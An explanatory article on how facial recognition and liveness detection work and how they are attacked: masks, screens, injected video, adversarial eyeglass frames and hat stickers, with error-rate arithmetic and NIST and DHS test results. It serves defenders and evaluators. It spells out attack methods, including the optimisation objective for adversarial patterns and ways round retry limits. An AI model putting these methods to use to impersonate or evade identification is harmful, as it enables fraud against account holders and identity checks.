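# Defeating facial recognition and falsifying the data that AI systems receive

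## How face recognition decides, and where false data can enter

Facial recognition software compares images of faces to decide whether they show the same person. Phones use it to recognise their owners, banks to open accounts remotely, border agencies to compare travellers with their passports, and police forces to search photograph collections for a suspect. Each of these systems relies on an image that somebody else supplies. An attacker can therefore cause a wrong result without altering the software, by holding a mask up to the camera, replacing the camera's video with a fabricated one, or putting a doctored photograph in a passport. Other machines that act on incoming data are vulnerable in the same way. Some cars measure distance with lidar, which times the return of laser pulses, and an attacker can send false pulses back. Satellite navigation receivers, the control rooms that read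 electricity meters, and software agents that exchange messages can be deceived similarly.

### From camera to decision

Every face comparison involves two photographs. The system obtains a reference photograph when a person enrols and a probe photograph when somebody later claims to be that person. In *Face Recognition*, a lecture from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother (2026) describes the steps that both photographs go through. A camera captures the image, then software detects the face and aligns it, usually by turning and scaling the picture until the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A deep neural network then converts the aligned face into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred. Embeddings of the same person's face lie close together.

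Developers train the network on a very large number of photographs labelled with names, adjusting it until pictures of the same person produce similar embeddings and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. No single number in an embedding represents a feature such as nose width or eye colour, and an embedding means little until the system compares it with another.

A common way to compare two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

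s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The cosine similarity s of two embeddings runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. For example, if a = (3, 4, 0) and b = (4, 3, 0), the products of their matching entries add up to 24 and each vector has length 5, so s = 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. For a and c = (0, 3, 4), s = 12/25 = 0.48. With a match threshold of 0.7, the system would decide that a and b show the same person and that a and c show different people.

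Nothing in the network dictates the threshold, T. The owner of the system chooses it, and in doing so chooses between two kinds of error:

FMR(T) = probability that s ≥ T when the images show different people

FNMR(T) = probability that s < T when the images show the same person

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold T lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. A bank that fears fraud will set T high and tolerate wrongly rejecting some customers.

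A raw score is hard to interpret without knowing which FMR it corresponds to, because commercial developers keep their methods secret and use their own scales. Grother illustrates this with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent algorithm gives the pair a score of 6,803.72 and another gives it 0.4118. Both are strong matches, since fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score as high. An algorithm from 2014 gives the same pair 2,521, but this is a weak match because the corresponding FMR is 0.48, meaning that nearly half of all pairs of different people would score as high.

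Even a well-measured FMR is an average over the people and pictures in the test. For one algorithm with a nominal FMR of 0.00003, about one in 33,000, Grother shows rates among men aged 20 to 35 that range from roughly one in 24,000 to one in 1,550, depending on where the men were born. Error rates also depend on picture quality. A tiny or sharply turned face causes missed matches, but it can also raise the similarity scores between strangers. Grother advises keeping anomalous images away from the network altogether. This matters for security as well as accuracy, because an attacker can supply the kind of picture for which nobody has measured the error rates.

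### One comparison or a million

Verification checks whether a person is who they claim to be, using one comparison. Identification determines who a person is by comparing the probe with every face in a stored collection, the gallery. Because identification makes many comparisons, the same FMR gives it a higher chance of at least one false match.

Suppose that the FMR is one in a million, the rate that Apple claims for unlocking a phone with Face ID. One stranger who tries one phone has a one-in-a-million chance. Now search a gallery of a million faces for somebody who is not in it. The expected number of false matches is the number of comparisons times the FMR:

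1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1

With a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million and a gallery of one million faces, the chance of at least one false match per search would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, if the comparisons were independent. At the same FMR, a gallery of 12 million would yield about twelve false matches per search. To limit false alarms in that larger gallery to one search in a thousand, the owner would need an FMR of about one in 12 billion. Real results differ from these estimates because galleries contain twins, siblings and people enrolled twice under different names.

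For searches, NIST therefore uses a separate pair of rates. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return any candidate at or above the threshold. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person at or above the threshold. Many police searches use no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the best candidates, however poor, and an officer chooses among them. If the suspect is not in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, and people are bad at comparing unfamiliar faces. Grother's examples include the mistaken arrests of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey.

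NIST's continuing Face Recognition Technology Evaluation tests algorithms on photographs that it withholds from developers. Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report* reports that the leading verification algorithms of August 2020 had an FNMR of 0.25% to 0.35%, at an FMR of one in a million for visa photographs and one in 100,000 for police mugshots. In the March 2026 edition, an algorithm with an FNMR of 1.08% on border photographs, again at an FMR of one in a million, ranked only 112th, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The two figures do not measure progress because the photographs differ, but the 2026 ranking shows how many algorithms now have an FNMR of about 1% or less.

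Searches are about as accurate. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a false negative identification rate of 0.15% at a false positive identification rate of one in a thousand for an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC. In an August 2026 press release, the French supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) said it ranked first in NIST's search of 12 million mugshots and had cut its errors on visa and border images by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The release gives ranks without the underlying error rates.

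Grother says that a search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed every time if the person is in the gallery, the stored picture is not too old, the image is of reasonable quality, and nobody has manipulated it.

### Nine places to interfere

In 2001 three IBM researchers, Ratha, Connell and Bolle, examined where an attacker could interfere with biometric systems, which recognise people by body or behaviour. The field still uses a diagram from their paper, *Enhancing security and privacy in biometrics-based authentication systems*. They were particularly worried about unattended remote applications, and gave e-commerce as an example in a companion report, *Secure User Authentication Using Automated Biometrics* (2001). Carta (2025) presents the current version of the diagram, with nine points, in *Injection attack*. Kévin Carta edited CEN/TS 18099, the European technical specification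 on injection attacks.

| Part of the system | What the attacker does there | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Shows it a false or altered face (presentation attack) | ISO/IEC 30107 |
| Image data on their way to processing | Inserts false images (injection attack) | CEN/TS 18099, ISO/IEC 25456 |
| Signal processing | Overrides the software that extracts the embedding | |
| Probe embedding on its way to comparison | Modifies it | |
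| Comparison | Overrides it | |
| Score on its way to the decision | Modifies it | |
| Decision | Overrides it | |
| Stored references | Replaces or modifies them | |
| Reference on its way to comparison | Modifies it | |

A presentation attack happens in the physical world, in front of a genuine, working camera. In an injection attack, the attacker substitutes a false camera for the real one or swaps the images in transit, so that the system processes images its own camera never took. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) accordingly places injected video at the sample capture and transmission stages of the 2001 model.

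Standards have lagged behind the attacks. ISO/IEC 30107, the international standard, covers only presentation attacks. CEN/TS 18099, which covers injection attacks, appeared in November 2024, and work on its international counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456, began in January 2025. These documents do not cover the remaining points in the table. Most of those require the attacker to break into the software or the database, so protecting them is a matter of ordinary computer security. The stored reference is an exception, because false data can enter it through the official procedure. Some passport offices accept photographs that applicants supply, and an applicant can submit a morph, a single photograph blended from two or more faces so that it matches each of them.

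A low FMR gives little protection against either a presentation or an injection attack. The rate measures how often the system wrongly matches strangers who show their own faces and don't try to resemble anyone. If an attacker uses a good photograph of the account holder, the comparison will correctly find that it shows the account holder. Such photographs are easy to get. Grother lists social media, weddings, conferences and company websites as sources, and says fingerprints and irises are much harder to collect from a distance. The attacker's chance of success therefore depends on whether the system detects that the face is false, rather than on a one-in-a-million false match.

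### What the attacker wants and knows

An impersonation attack makes the system mistake the attacker for another person, which requires a similarity of at least T to that person's reference. An evasion attack keeps the system from recognising the attacker, which requires a similarity below T to the attacker's own earlier photographs. Evasion suits someone on a watchlist, or someone already enrolled under one name who wants to enrol again under another.

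Raising the threshold T to keep impersonators out also makes evasion easier, because an evader's similarity score doesn't have to drop as far to fall below it. A border agency that uses the same algorithm to verify passports and search a watchlist may want a different threshold for each task.

Ordinary changes of appearance are a poor way to evade a current system. Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it using earlier and later pictures of himself. Fifteen algorithms from around 2023 ranked the right portrait first, with a high score, when the search picture showed him in sunglasses or with his head turned 60 degrees. In a 2026 repeat with ten algorithms, a search with a full-profile picture also succeeded. The test used only one man's face, and searches with some of his other pictures still failed, but it suggests why serious evaders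 turn to methods that exploit how the network computes its answer.

How well they can do that depends on what they know. A white-box attacker has the model and can calculate whether making each pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the similarity score (the gradient of s with respect to the image). The attacker changes the pixels to move the score in the desired direction, then recalculates and repeats. The result is an adversarial pattern, a change to the input, computed by optimisation, that makes the network give the wrong output.

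A black-box attacker sees only the system's answers. The attacker can submit many slightly different pictures and keep the changes that help, which is far easier if the system returns a numerical score rather than just a yes or no. The attacker can also compute the pattern on a different model they have and hope it also works on the target system. Owners can slow black-box attacks by hiding scores and limiting attempts, but they should not rely on secrecy alone, since Kurmankhojayev and colleagues cite published attacks of both kinds in research on fake faces.

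### Detectors make two kinds of error as well

Since the comparison cannot establish that a face is genuine, systems add a separate detector for that purpose. It may be a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera at that moment, or a test of whether the video comes from a real camera at all. Like the comparison, the detector produces a score and applies a threshold. Let d be a suspicion score, and let the detector reject every session in which d reaches a threshold τ:

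APCER(τ) = probability that d < τ when the session is an attack

BPCER(τ) = probability that d ≥ τ when the session is genuine

The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that it rejects as attacks. Lowering τ makes the detector stricter, so the APCER falls and the BPCER rises. Lowering both rates requires a better detector or better input data.

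Setting a detector to let through fewer attacks can make it reject many more genuine users. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues, who work for the Kazakh company Verigram, built a detector for injected video and tested it on a held-out part of a collection with 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. When they set it to let through 10% of the attacks, it rejected 14.6% of genuine users. When they set it to let through 1%, it rejected 68.3%, and at 0.1% it rejected 91.7%.

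The last figure is less reliable than the others because the test set, a fifth of the collection, held only about 560 attacks, and 0.1% of 560 is less than one attack. The researchers also got noticeably better results with a larger training set. The general trade-off is more reliable than the exact figures, and the researchers recommend running such a detector at a lenient setting, with other checks behind it.

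Genuine users usually far outnumber attackers, so the BPCER matters more than it seems to. Suppose one session in a thousand is an attack and the detector runs at the most lenient of the three settings. Out of 100,000 sessions, it would stop 90 of the 100 attacks and about 14,600 genuine users. Fewer than one in a hundred alarms would be for an actual attack. An APCER also applies only to the attacks tested. A detector that stops every printed photograph may have no defence against a silicone mask, so a figure for "attacks" in general means little unless the reader knows which attacks the testers tried.

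### From faces to any stream of data

The same analysis applies to systems that don't process faces. A sensor measures something in the world (the source), a link carries the measurement, and a model acts on the data it receives. An attacker can present something false to the sensor, such as a mask in front of a camera, or put false data on the link, such as injected video. When one computer sends a message to another, there may be no physical sensor, and the source is the program that wrote the message.

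The receiver needs data that come from the claimed source, have not been altered on the way, and are fresh. Injected video fails the first requirement because it comes from a program that poses as the phone's camera. If an attacker intercepts a real video and changes the face in it, the source is genuine but the data have been altered. Freshness is the easiest requirement to overlook. In a replay, the attacker records genuine data and sends them again later as if they were new. The recording may show the right person in front of the right camera, but at an earlier time. Digital signatures, combined with a time stamp or a number that the receiver issues for one use, can provide evidence that the data meet all three requirements.

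Data can come from the right device, unaltered and current, and still be false. A hand closed around a thermometer makes the room seem warmer than it is, and a mask can mislead a camera that nobody has tampered with. Inspecting the sender or the link cannot establish whether the data is true, because truth depends on how the data relates to the world. The receiver has to compare the data with something outside the stream, such as a second sensor of a different kind, a physical limit that the reading should respect, or an official who looks at the traveller's face, and the attacker then has to get past that check as well.

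## Photographs, screens and masks shown to the camera

A presentation attack requires only something to put in front of the camera. The attacker may hold up a printed picture, play a video on a tablet, wear a paper or silicone mask, or alter their own face with make-up, a false beard or a surgical mask. Attackers use pictures and masks of another person to impersonate that person, and usually use disguises to avoid being recognized. Some attackers wear computed patterns, which the next section covers. Detectors look for physical differences between what the attacker shows and a bare, living face.

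### What gives each attack away

A printed photograph is flat, so turning it just makes the whole face narrower. When a real head turns, the nose moves in front of the far cheek and one ear disappears from view. Bending the paper curves it in one direction, like the label on a tin, but the nose still doesn't stick out. A paper mask has similar faults and visible edges. Paper also reflects lamplight differently from skin.

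A screen is flat as well, and it can add an interference pattern. The display has a regular grid of pixels and the camera's sensor has a grid of its own. If the spacing of the two grids is nearly the same, the picture shows broad bands, known as moiré. Suppose that the sensor has f_c rows of elements per millimetre, and that the lens projects f_s rows of screen pixels onto each millimetre of the sensor. The distance between bands is then

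spacing = 1 / |f_s − f_c|

If a camera sensor has 200 rows per millimetre and the screen's image on it has 190, moiré bands appear 0.1 mm apart on the sensor, or every 20 rows of the photograph. Software can easily find such a regular pattern. But the bands vanish if the lens cannot resolve individual screen pixels, so a photograph without them may still be of a screen.

A whole-head silicone mask may be detectable from how its surface reflects light, even though it is not flat like a photograph and has no pixels like a screen. Some light enters skin, scatters and comes back out after blood and melanin have absorbed part of it. A mask can match the resulting colour in ordinary light but still differ from skin at other wavelengths. For example, the water in skin strongly absorbs infrared light at around 1,450 nanometres, while dry mask materials tend to reflect more of it. Ordinary camera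 sensors cannot record that wavelength, so this test needs special equipment.

A living face also changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat, because blood absorbs green light and the amount of blood in the skin rises and falls. Software can average the colour of the cheeks in each frame and look for a rhythm of one or two beats per second. A printed photograph has no such rhythm, and a thick mask hides the wearer's. The signal is faint, so finding it takes several seconds of steady video, and compressing the file can erase it. A pulse also doesn't prove that the person is present, since a recording of the account holder can contain their pulse.

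A person in disguise has real skin, depth and a pulse, so the detector can look only for the added material. Many honest people also wear make-up or surgical masks. According to *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rules the FIDO Alliance, an industry group, uses to certify biometric products, attack detection cannot infer a person's intent. The system's owner has to decide whether a covered face counts as an attack.

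### Passive and active detection

A passive detector analyses only the image or video, so the user doesn't have to do anything. Developers train a neural network on pictures labelled as genuine or as attacks, and the network gives each new picture a suspicion score. Because the detector needs only the picture, it can run on a remote server and work with any camera. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, give the example of a passport photograph taken in a shop, which the passport office could check on receipt.

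An active detector asks the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head, or it lights the face and examines the reflections. The request has to be unpredictable. If the system asks for three head movements and chooses each at random from four directions, a video recorded in advance has a 1 in 64 chance of showing the right sequence. Random requests do little against masks, since the wearer can turn their head when asked. Lighting tests the shape of the face. A lamp to one side leaves the far side of a nose in shadow, while a flat photograph brightens fairly evenly. Changing the light in a random sequence can also help expose video that never passed through the camera, as a later section explains.

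Depth and infrared sensors make some of these differences much easier to measure. A depth sensor measures the distance to many points on the face, for instance by timing reflected light. Software can then fit a flat surface to the points:

z = ax + by + c

Here z is the distance at position (x, y), and a, b and c describe the tilt and position of the surface. A flat photograph fits this equation closely at any tilt, but a real face does not, because the nose lies a few centimetres in front of the cheeks. An infrared camera with its own lamp catches most screens, because phone and tablet displays emit almost no infrared light and the face they show does not appear in the infrared image. Some printing inks also fade or vanish in infrared.

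A well-made mask has the right shape, so checking depth alone will not stop it. Researchers have built datasets that let developers combine depth with colour and infrared images. In the dataset that Liu (2019) describes in *Multi-Modal Face Anti-Spoofing Attack Detection Challenge at CVPR2019*, each sample has one genuine clip and six attack clips, recorded in all three forms. Many remote services cannot rely on depth or infrared sensors because they have to accept whatever camera the customer owns.

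### What NIST measured in 2023

The largest public test of passive detectors took place at NIST in early 2023. Ngan and colleagues ran 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers on about 21,000 genuine images and 20,000 attacks of nine types. They tested all 82 on detecting impersonation, using five of the attack types, and 27 of them also on detecting evasion, using all nine. They named only the three types that several developers' algorithms detected well, and withheld the others to discourage developers from tuning their software to the test.

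The table shows the lowest error rates that any algorithm achieved. The APCER columns give the share of attacks missed when the detector rejected 1% of genuine images. The BPCER columns give the share of genuine images rejected when the detector missed 1% of attacks.

| Attack type | Impersonation: APCER | Impersonation: BPCER | Evasion: APCER | Evasion: BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed or displayed photograph | 0% | 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
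| The same, with frame and hands out of view | 0.5% | 0.6% | 6% | 5.2% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% | 5% | 1.4% |
| Protective face mask | not tested | not tested | 0% | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% | 13% | 15.1% |
| Undisclosed type 2 | not tested | not tested | 12% | 3.5% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% | 62% | 19.1% |
| Undisclosed type 5 | not tested | not tested | 0% | 0.05% |
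| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 14% | 3.5% |
| Undisclosed type 9 | not tested | not tested | 5.2% | 2.8% |

No customer could have bought this performance in 2023, because different algorithms had the best results against different attacks. Some algorithms caught two or three types, but "none caught them all", Ngan said in NIST's announcement.

The zero error rate for silicone masks should also be treated with some caution, because the test had only 207 such images. As a rule of thumb, if N independent attempts produce no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true error rate is about 3/N. For 207 images that is about 1.4%, and the limit would be higher if many of the images showed the same few masks.

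Algorithms were generally worse at detecting the same attacks when the task was to detect evasion. The lowest APCER for silicone masks, for example, rose from 0% to 5%. Ngan and colleagues take such differences as evidence that developers designed the two functions for different kinds of attack. Many algorithms made fewer errors with video than with a single still, although the improvement varied greatly and the test included only ten videos of silicone masks.

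Combining algorithms gave a more dependable improvement. The researchers added the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms for each image. This sum beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack and on most types of evasion.

An invented example shows why adding the algorithms' scores helps. In the NIST test, a score of +1 meant certainty that the picture showed an attack, and −1 certainty that the face was genuine. Suppose four algorithms give a mask 0.9, −0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, and give a genuine face −0.8, 0.3, −0.9 and −0.6. With a threshold of zero, the second algorithm gets both pictures wrong. But the totals are 1.6 for the mask and −2.0 for the genuine face, so the combined score gets both right. Adding helps to the extent that the algorithms make different mistakes, and an attack that fools all four will still get through.

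These results are for software from early 2023. The researchers did not test active detection, depth or infrared sensors, or injected video.

### Attacks missing from the training data

A network learns whatever distinguishes the genuine pictures from the attacks in its training data, and this need not include anything about living faces in general. Suppose a detector measures flatness and screen bands, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and rejects any picture whose total exceeds 0.5. A printed photograph might score 0.9 for flatness and 0 for bands, and a tablet 0.9 and 0.6, so the detector rejects both. A silicone mask scores close to zero on both measures, as a real face does, so the detector accepts it. Adding more photographs and tablets to the training data would not help, because the detector already rejects all of them.

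Real networks can also rely on clues that have little to do with the face. Most of the photograph attacks in the NIST test showed the edge of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it, and the detectors partly relied on these. When Ngan and colleagues used zoomed-in views of the same attack that left out the edges and hands, every algorithm's error rate increased, in some cases considerably. The lowest APCER for evasion rose from 0.9% to 6%.

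New attacks are likely to do better than these figures suggest. Every attack that NIST used was publicly documented, so developers could have prepared for it. Attackers can use an unlimited range of objects, and any training collection contains only some of them. Changing the camera can also make detection less accurate, because the network may have learned the noise and colours of one group of phones.

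Developers can add each new attack to the training data once they discover it, but the detector remains exposed until then. They can also train a detector on genuine faces alone and have it reject anything unusual. In principle this catches unfamiliar attacks, but it also tends to reject genuine users who have an unusual camera, odd lighting or a bandage, which raises the BPCER.

### The Remote Identity Validation Rally

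The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests both complete systems with live users and software on stored pictures. Its first demonstration involved 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks. Two of the six active systems and two of the 15 passive ones stopped every attack, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The median system missed 2% of printed and displayed photographs, but one missed 88%. Active systems made more errors with genuine users. The median one accepted 85% of them, and the error rate was 20% for people aged 46 and over, compared with 9% for younger adults.

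DHS followed this with the Remote Identity Validation Rally, whose results on presentation attacks appeared in 2026. It set a limit and a stricter goal for each error rate. Of the six active systems, three met the APCER limit and two met the 5% BPCER limit. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 passive systems met the BPCER limit but only one met the APCER limit. Most passive systems therefore rejected few genuine users but let through too many attacks.

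The successful passive system, from the US company Paravision, had an APCER of 1.7% and a BPCER below 0.5%. IDEMIA Public Security's active system met every limit, with an APCER of 3.3% and a BPCER of 4.8%. Another active system accepted no attacks but rejected 6% of genuine users, just over the limit. The passive system's software took 2.3 seconds to run, while a transaction with IDEMIA's system took 23 seconds on average, including the time the user spent following instructions.

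These figures do not show that passive detection is now better. Aware (2026), a supplier that took part, explains that DHS tested active systems with live people and passive systems on pictures it had already collected. The passive systems therefore never had to get a usable picture from someone struggling with their phone. Aware announced that no attacks succeeded against its active system in two of the test's attack classes, or against its passive system in a third. These selected results cannot be compared with an APCER for a whole test.

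DHS reported weaker results for the field in a webinar on 30 September 2026. When testers used the attack object that worked best against the systems as a group, the median system detected only 53% of attempts, according to Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*. Telling one face from another is evidently much easier than recognising a well-chosen fake, since systems in the rally's separate test of face comparison detected 99.99% of impostors in more than 7.8 million attempts.

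About a quarter of genuine users failed to complete the whole remote process. The median success rates were 99% for face comparison, 96% for presentation attack detection and 79% for the document check, so the document check accounts for most of the failures. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall success rate of 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.79 = 0.75.

On 21 September 2026, DHS announced a second rally, which will also cover AI-generated documents and faces (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). Applications for the presentation attack test should open in December, with testing continuing into 2027. DHS plans to change the attack objects regularly, which should make it harder for developers to prepare for particular ones. According to Biometric Update, companies will stay anonymous by default until the third rally, so a buyer has to ask a supplier which results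 are the supplier's.

### Test levels and certificates

Suppliers more often advertise a level in a laboratory test. FaceTec, which sells liveness checks, attributes three levels to ISO/IEC 30107-3, the part of the international standard on testing and reporting. But iBeta's *Innovatrics PAD Level 1 Test Final Report* (2020) lists them as "iBeta Levels of PAD Testing", which suggests that they come from the laboratory rather than the standard. Level 1 covers basic attacks such as photographs and video replays. Level 2 adds masks and other more elaborate objects, and Level 3 covers attacks that require much more effort, skill and money.

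Five suppliers recently passed Level 2 without a single successful attack, according to Biometric Update's *Five vendors clear iBeta PAD Level 2 as biometric security benchmark rises*. The DHS median detection rate of 53% is much lower, but it is for the median system against the most effective attack object, while suppliers choose which products to submit to a laboratory and which results to announce. A laboratory result also applies only to the version and conditions tested, so updating the app or using a different phone may change it.

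The FIDO Alliance's published pass marks for remote identity checks allow a system to accept at most 7% of attacks of any one type and 4% of attacks overall, in tests with 14 attack types and 15 people. For biometric login devices, the limit is 15% or 7%, depending on the level. A much looser draft from January 2018 tolerated acceptance rates of almost 50% for some attack types, as long as most stayed below 20%.

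FIDO's rate differs from an APCER because it counts an attack as successful only if the face also matches the victim's reference. If a detector accepts 10% of masks and half of those match, the APCER is 10% but the FIDO rate is 5%, which is within the limit for a single type of attack. The FIDO rate is a sensible measure of impersonation, but it is of little use for measuring evasion, where the attacker does not want to match.

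### Ten tries instead of one

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in n tries is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The best passive system in the rally had an APCER of 1.7%, so an attacker who tries ten times has about a 16% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.983¹⁰ = 0.158), assuming the false face also matches the account holder. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

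| Attacks accepted per try | 3 tries | 5 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (best passive system in the rally) | 5% | 8% | 16% |
| 3.3% (IDEMIA's active system) | 10% | 15% | 29% |
| 7% (FIDO limit for one attack type) | 20% | 30% | 52% |
| 47% (median system against the most successful attack object) | 85% | 96% | over 99% |

Successive tries are rarely independent, because the attacker usually uses the same mask, phone and room. Suppose that 1.7% of masks fool the detector every time and the rest never do. An attacker with a randomly chosen mask then has a 1.7% chance of success, whether they try it once or ten times. Whenever masks differ in quality and each attacker keeps using the same one, the formula overstates the average chance of success.

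Attackers can also learn from each rejection and change the lighting or the mask before trying again. A message that explains the rejection makes this easier. If their chance of success rises with each try, the formula understates the risk. An average APCER is a poor measure of this risk, because the attacker will eventually settle on the object that works best.

Limiting the number of tries reduces the risk in both cases. If each try independently has a 1.7% chance of success, allowing three instead of ten cuts the attacker's chance from 16% to 5%. Most genuine users would not notice the limit, since at a BPCER of 4.8% only about one in 9,000 would fail three independent tries. But genuine users' failures are not independent either, and someone whose phone or eyesight makes the task difficult may fail every time. The age difference in the first DHS demonstration suggests that a strict limit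 would lock out older users more often.

Under the FIDO Alliance's definitions, one transaction may contain several attempts, for example when the system prompts the user to move to better light. A limit of five transactions may therefore give an attacker more than five chances to adjust the picture.

Limiting failed attempts on each account does not stop an attacker who has photographs of many account holders. If each attempt has a 1.7% chance of success, one attempt on each of 1,000 accounts would yield 17 accepted attacks on average, without reaching the limit on any account. To stop this, the service also has to count failures by device or network connection.

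A service also needs another way in for genuine users who reach the limit. In an example from the FIDO Alliance, a login device allows five face transactions and then switches to another method, such as a PIN. An attacker who already knows the PIN can fail five times on purpose and then log in with it, without a convincing mask.

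## Glasses, makeup and printed patterns designed against the network

An attacker computes the colours of an adversarial pattern to change the network's embedding of a face. The pattern goes on glasses, a sticker or the skin, and a genuine camera then photographs a real, living face. The pattern need not hide the face or make it look like anyone else's, and a bystander may see only a few stripes or blotches.

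### Why small changes add up

Consider the simplest possible recogniser, which multiplies every input value xᵢ by a fixed weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

s = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Suppose an attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by a small amount e, and lowers every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. All the changes then push the score in the same direction, and it rises by

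Δs = e × Σ |wᵢ|

A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels, a common input size for face networks, contains 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 values. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and every weight has a size of 0.002. If the attacker changes each value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 37,632 × 0.002 / 255 = 0.295. At a match threshold of 0.7, that is enough to lift a stranger's score from 0.45 to 0.745, and nobody would see the difference. If the same changes had random signs, most would cancel out, and the typical shift would be smaller by a factor of √37,632, or 194, leaving about 0.0015. This is why a computed pattern can defeat a network that copes well with random camera noise.

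Real networks are not linear, but their units each add up weighted inputs. For small changes to a given image, the score therefore behaves almost like the sum above, with the gradient in place of the weights. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) describes this as the later of two explanations for adversarial inputs. Researchers had first supposed that these inputs were rare blind spots that existed because no training set covers every possible image.

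Glasses cover only a small part of the picture, so each value under them has to change more. The frames that Sharif and colleagues used covered about 6.5% of the image. In the linear example, the attacker would have to change each of those values by about 15 steps instead of one to get the same shift. These larger changes make the pattern visible, but they also help it survive printing. When the researchers let their software alter the whole face in an image file, the software changed each pixel by only 1.7 steps on average. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 steps, which would have obscured such small changes.

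### What the attacker optimises

To find a pattern that works when worn, the attacker searches for the colours r that make the following sum as small as possible:

meanₜ D(f(xₜ(r)), e\*) + α × TV(r) + β × NP(r)

xₜ(r) is a picture of the attacker wearing the pattern under conditions t, f is the network that turns the picture into an embedding, and e\* is the target's embedding. D is the distance between the two embeddings, for instance 1 minus their cosine similarity. For evasion, e\* is the attacker's own embedding and the first term has a minus sign, so the search maximises the distance. The weights α and β set how much each penalty counts.

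The first term is an average over many pictures with different poses, lighting and distances, because a pattern computed for one photograph may fail as soon as the wearer turns their head. Sharif and colleagues used a set of photographs of each wearer and moved the frames slightly at every step of the calculation. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes later methods that also simulate the colour fringes that lenses produce, the way a sticker deforms, and the three-dimensional shape of the face. However, a pattern that has to work in many conditions is usually weaker in any one of them.

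TV stands for total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(r) = Σ √((rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

A row of ten pixels that alternates between black (0) and white (1) has a total variation of 9, because it has nine jumps of 1, while a row of five black pixels followed by five white ones has a total variation of 1. The penalty on total variation steers the search away from fine speckle, which a camera would blur, and towards larger patches of colour, which also look more natural.

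NP, the non-printability score, penalises colours that printers cannot reproduce. For each pixel, Sharif and colleagues multiplied together its distances from all the colours in a printable set. The product is zero if the pixel matches any of those colours and high if it is far from all of them. Komkov and Petiushko (2019) left this penalty out of *AdvHat* because it made no difference in their experiments.

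### Early physical tests

Sharif and colleagues printed the fronts of eyeglass frames on glossy paper, for about 22 cents a pair, and fixed them to real glasses. Three of the researchers wore them in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera. They had full knowledge of the two networks, having trained one to recognise 10 people and the other 143. In five of the six evasion tests, the network failed to identify the wearer in at least 97% of pictures. In the sixth, the normal frames never worked, but larger ones did in 80% of pictures. The researchers suspect that the network associated glasses with the man in that test, who was the only one of the three wearing glasses in its training pictures.

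Impersonation was less dependable, with success rates from 16% to 100% depending on the wearer and the target. These networks always returned the most likely person on their list, however low the probability. When the researchers required a minimum probability for a match, the rate at which one of the men passed as the actress Milla Jovovich fell from 88% to 48%, and the two weakest attacks stopped working. The same researchers later claimed to have made more robust and less conspicuous frames in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019).

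Komkov and Petiushko replaced the frames with a rectangular colour sticker on a hat. Their software simulated how the paper would bend and tilt on the wearer's forehead. Ten people each wore a sticker computed for them using full knowledge of ArcFace, an open research network. Most stickers lowered the wearer's similarity score against their own photograph by more than 0.5, and only one wearer still scored above 0.2. The two smallest reductions were for children under ten, whose scores were already low without the sticker. Four people also tried their stickers in other poses and lighting. The stickers still worked, but scores rose as the wearer leaned back and less of the sticker was visible.

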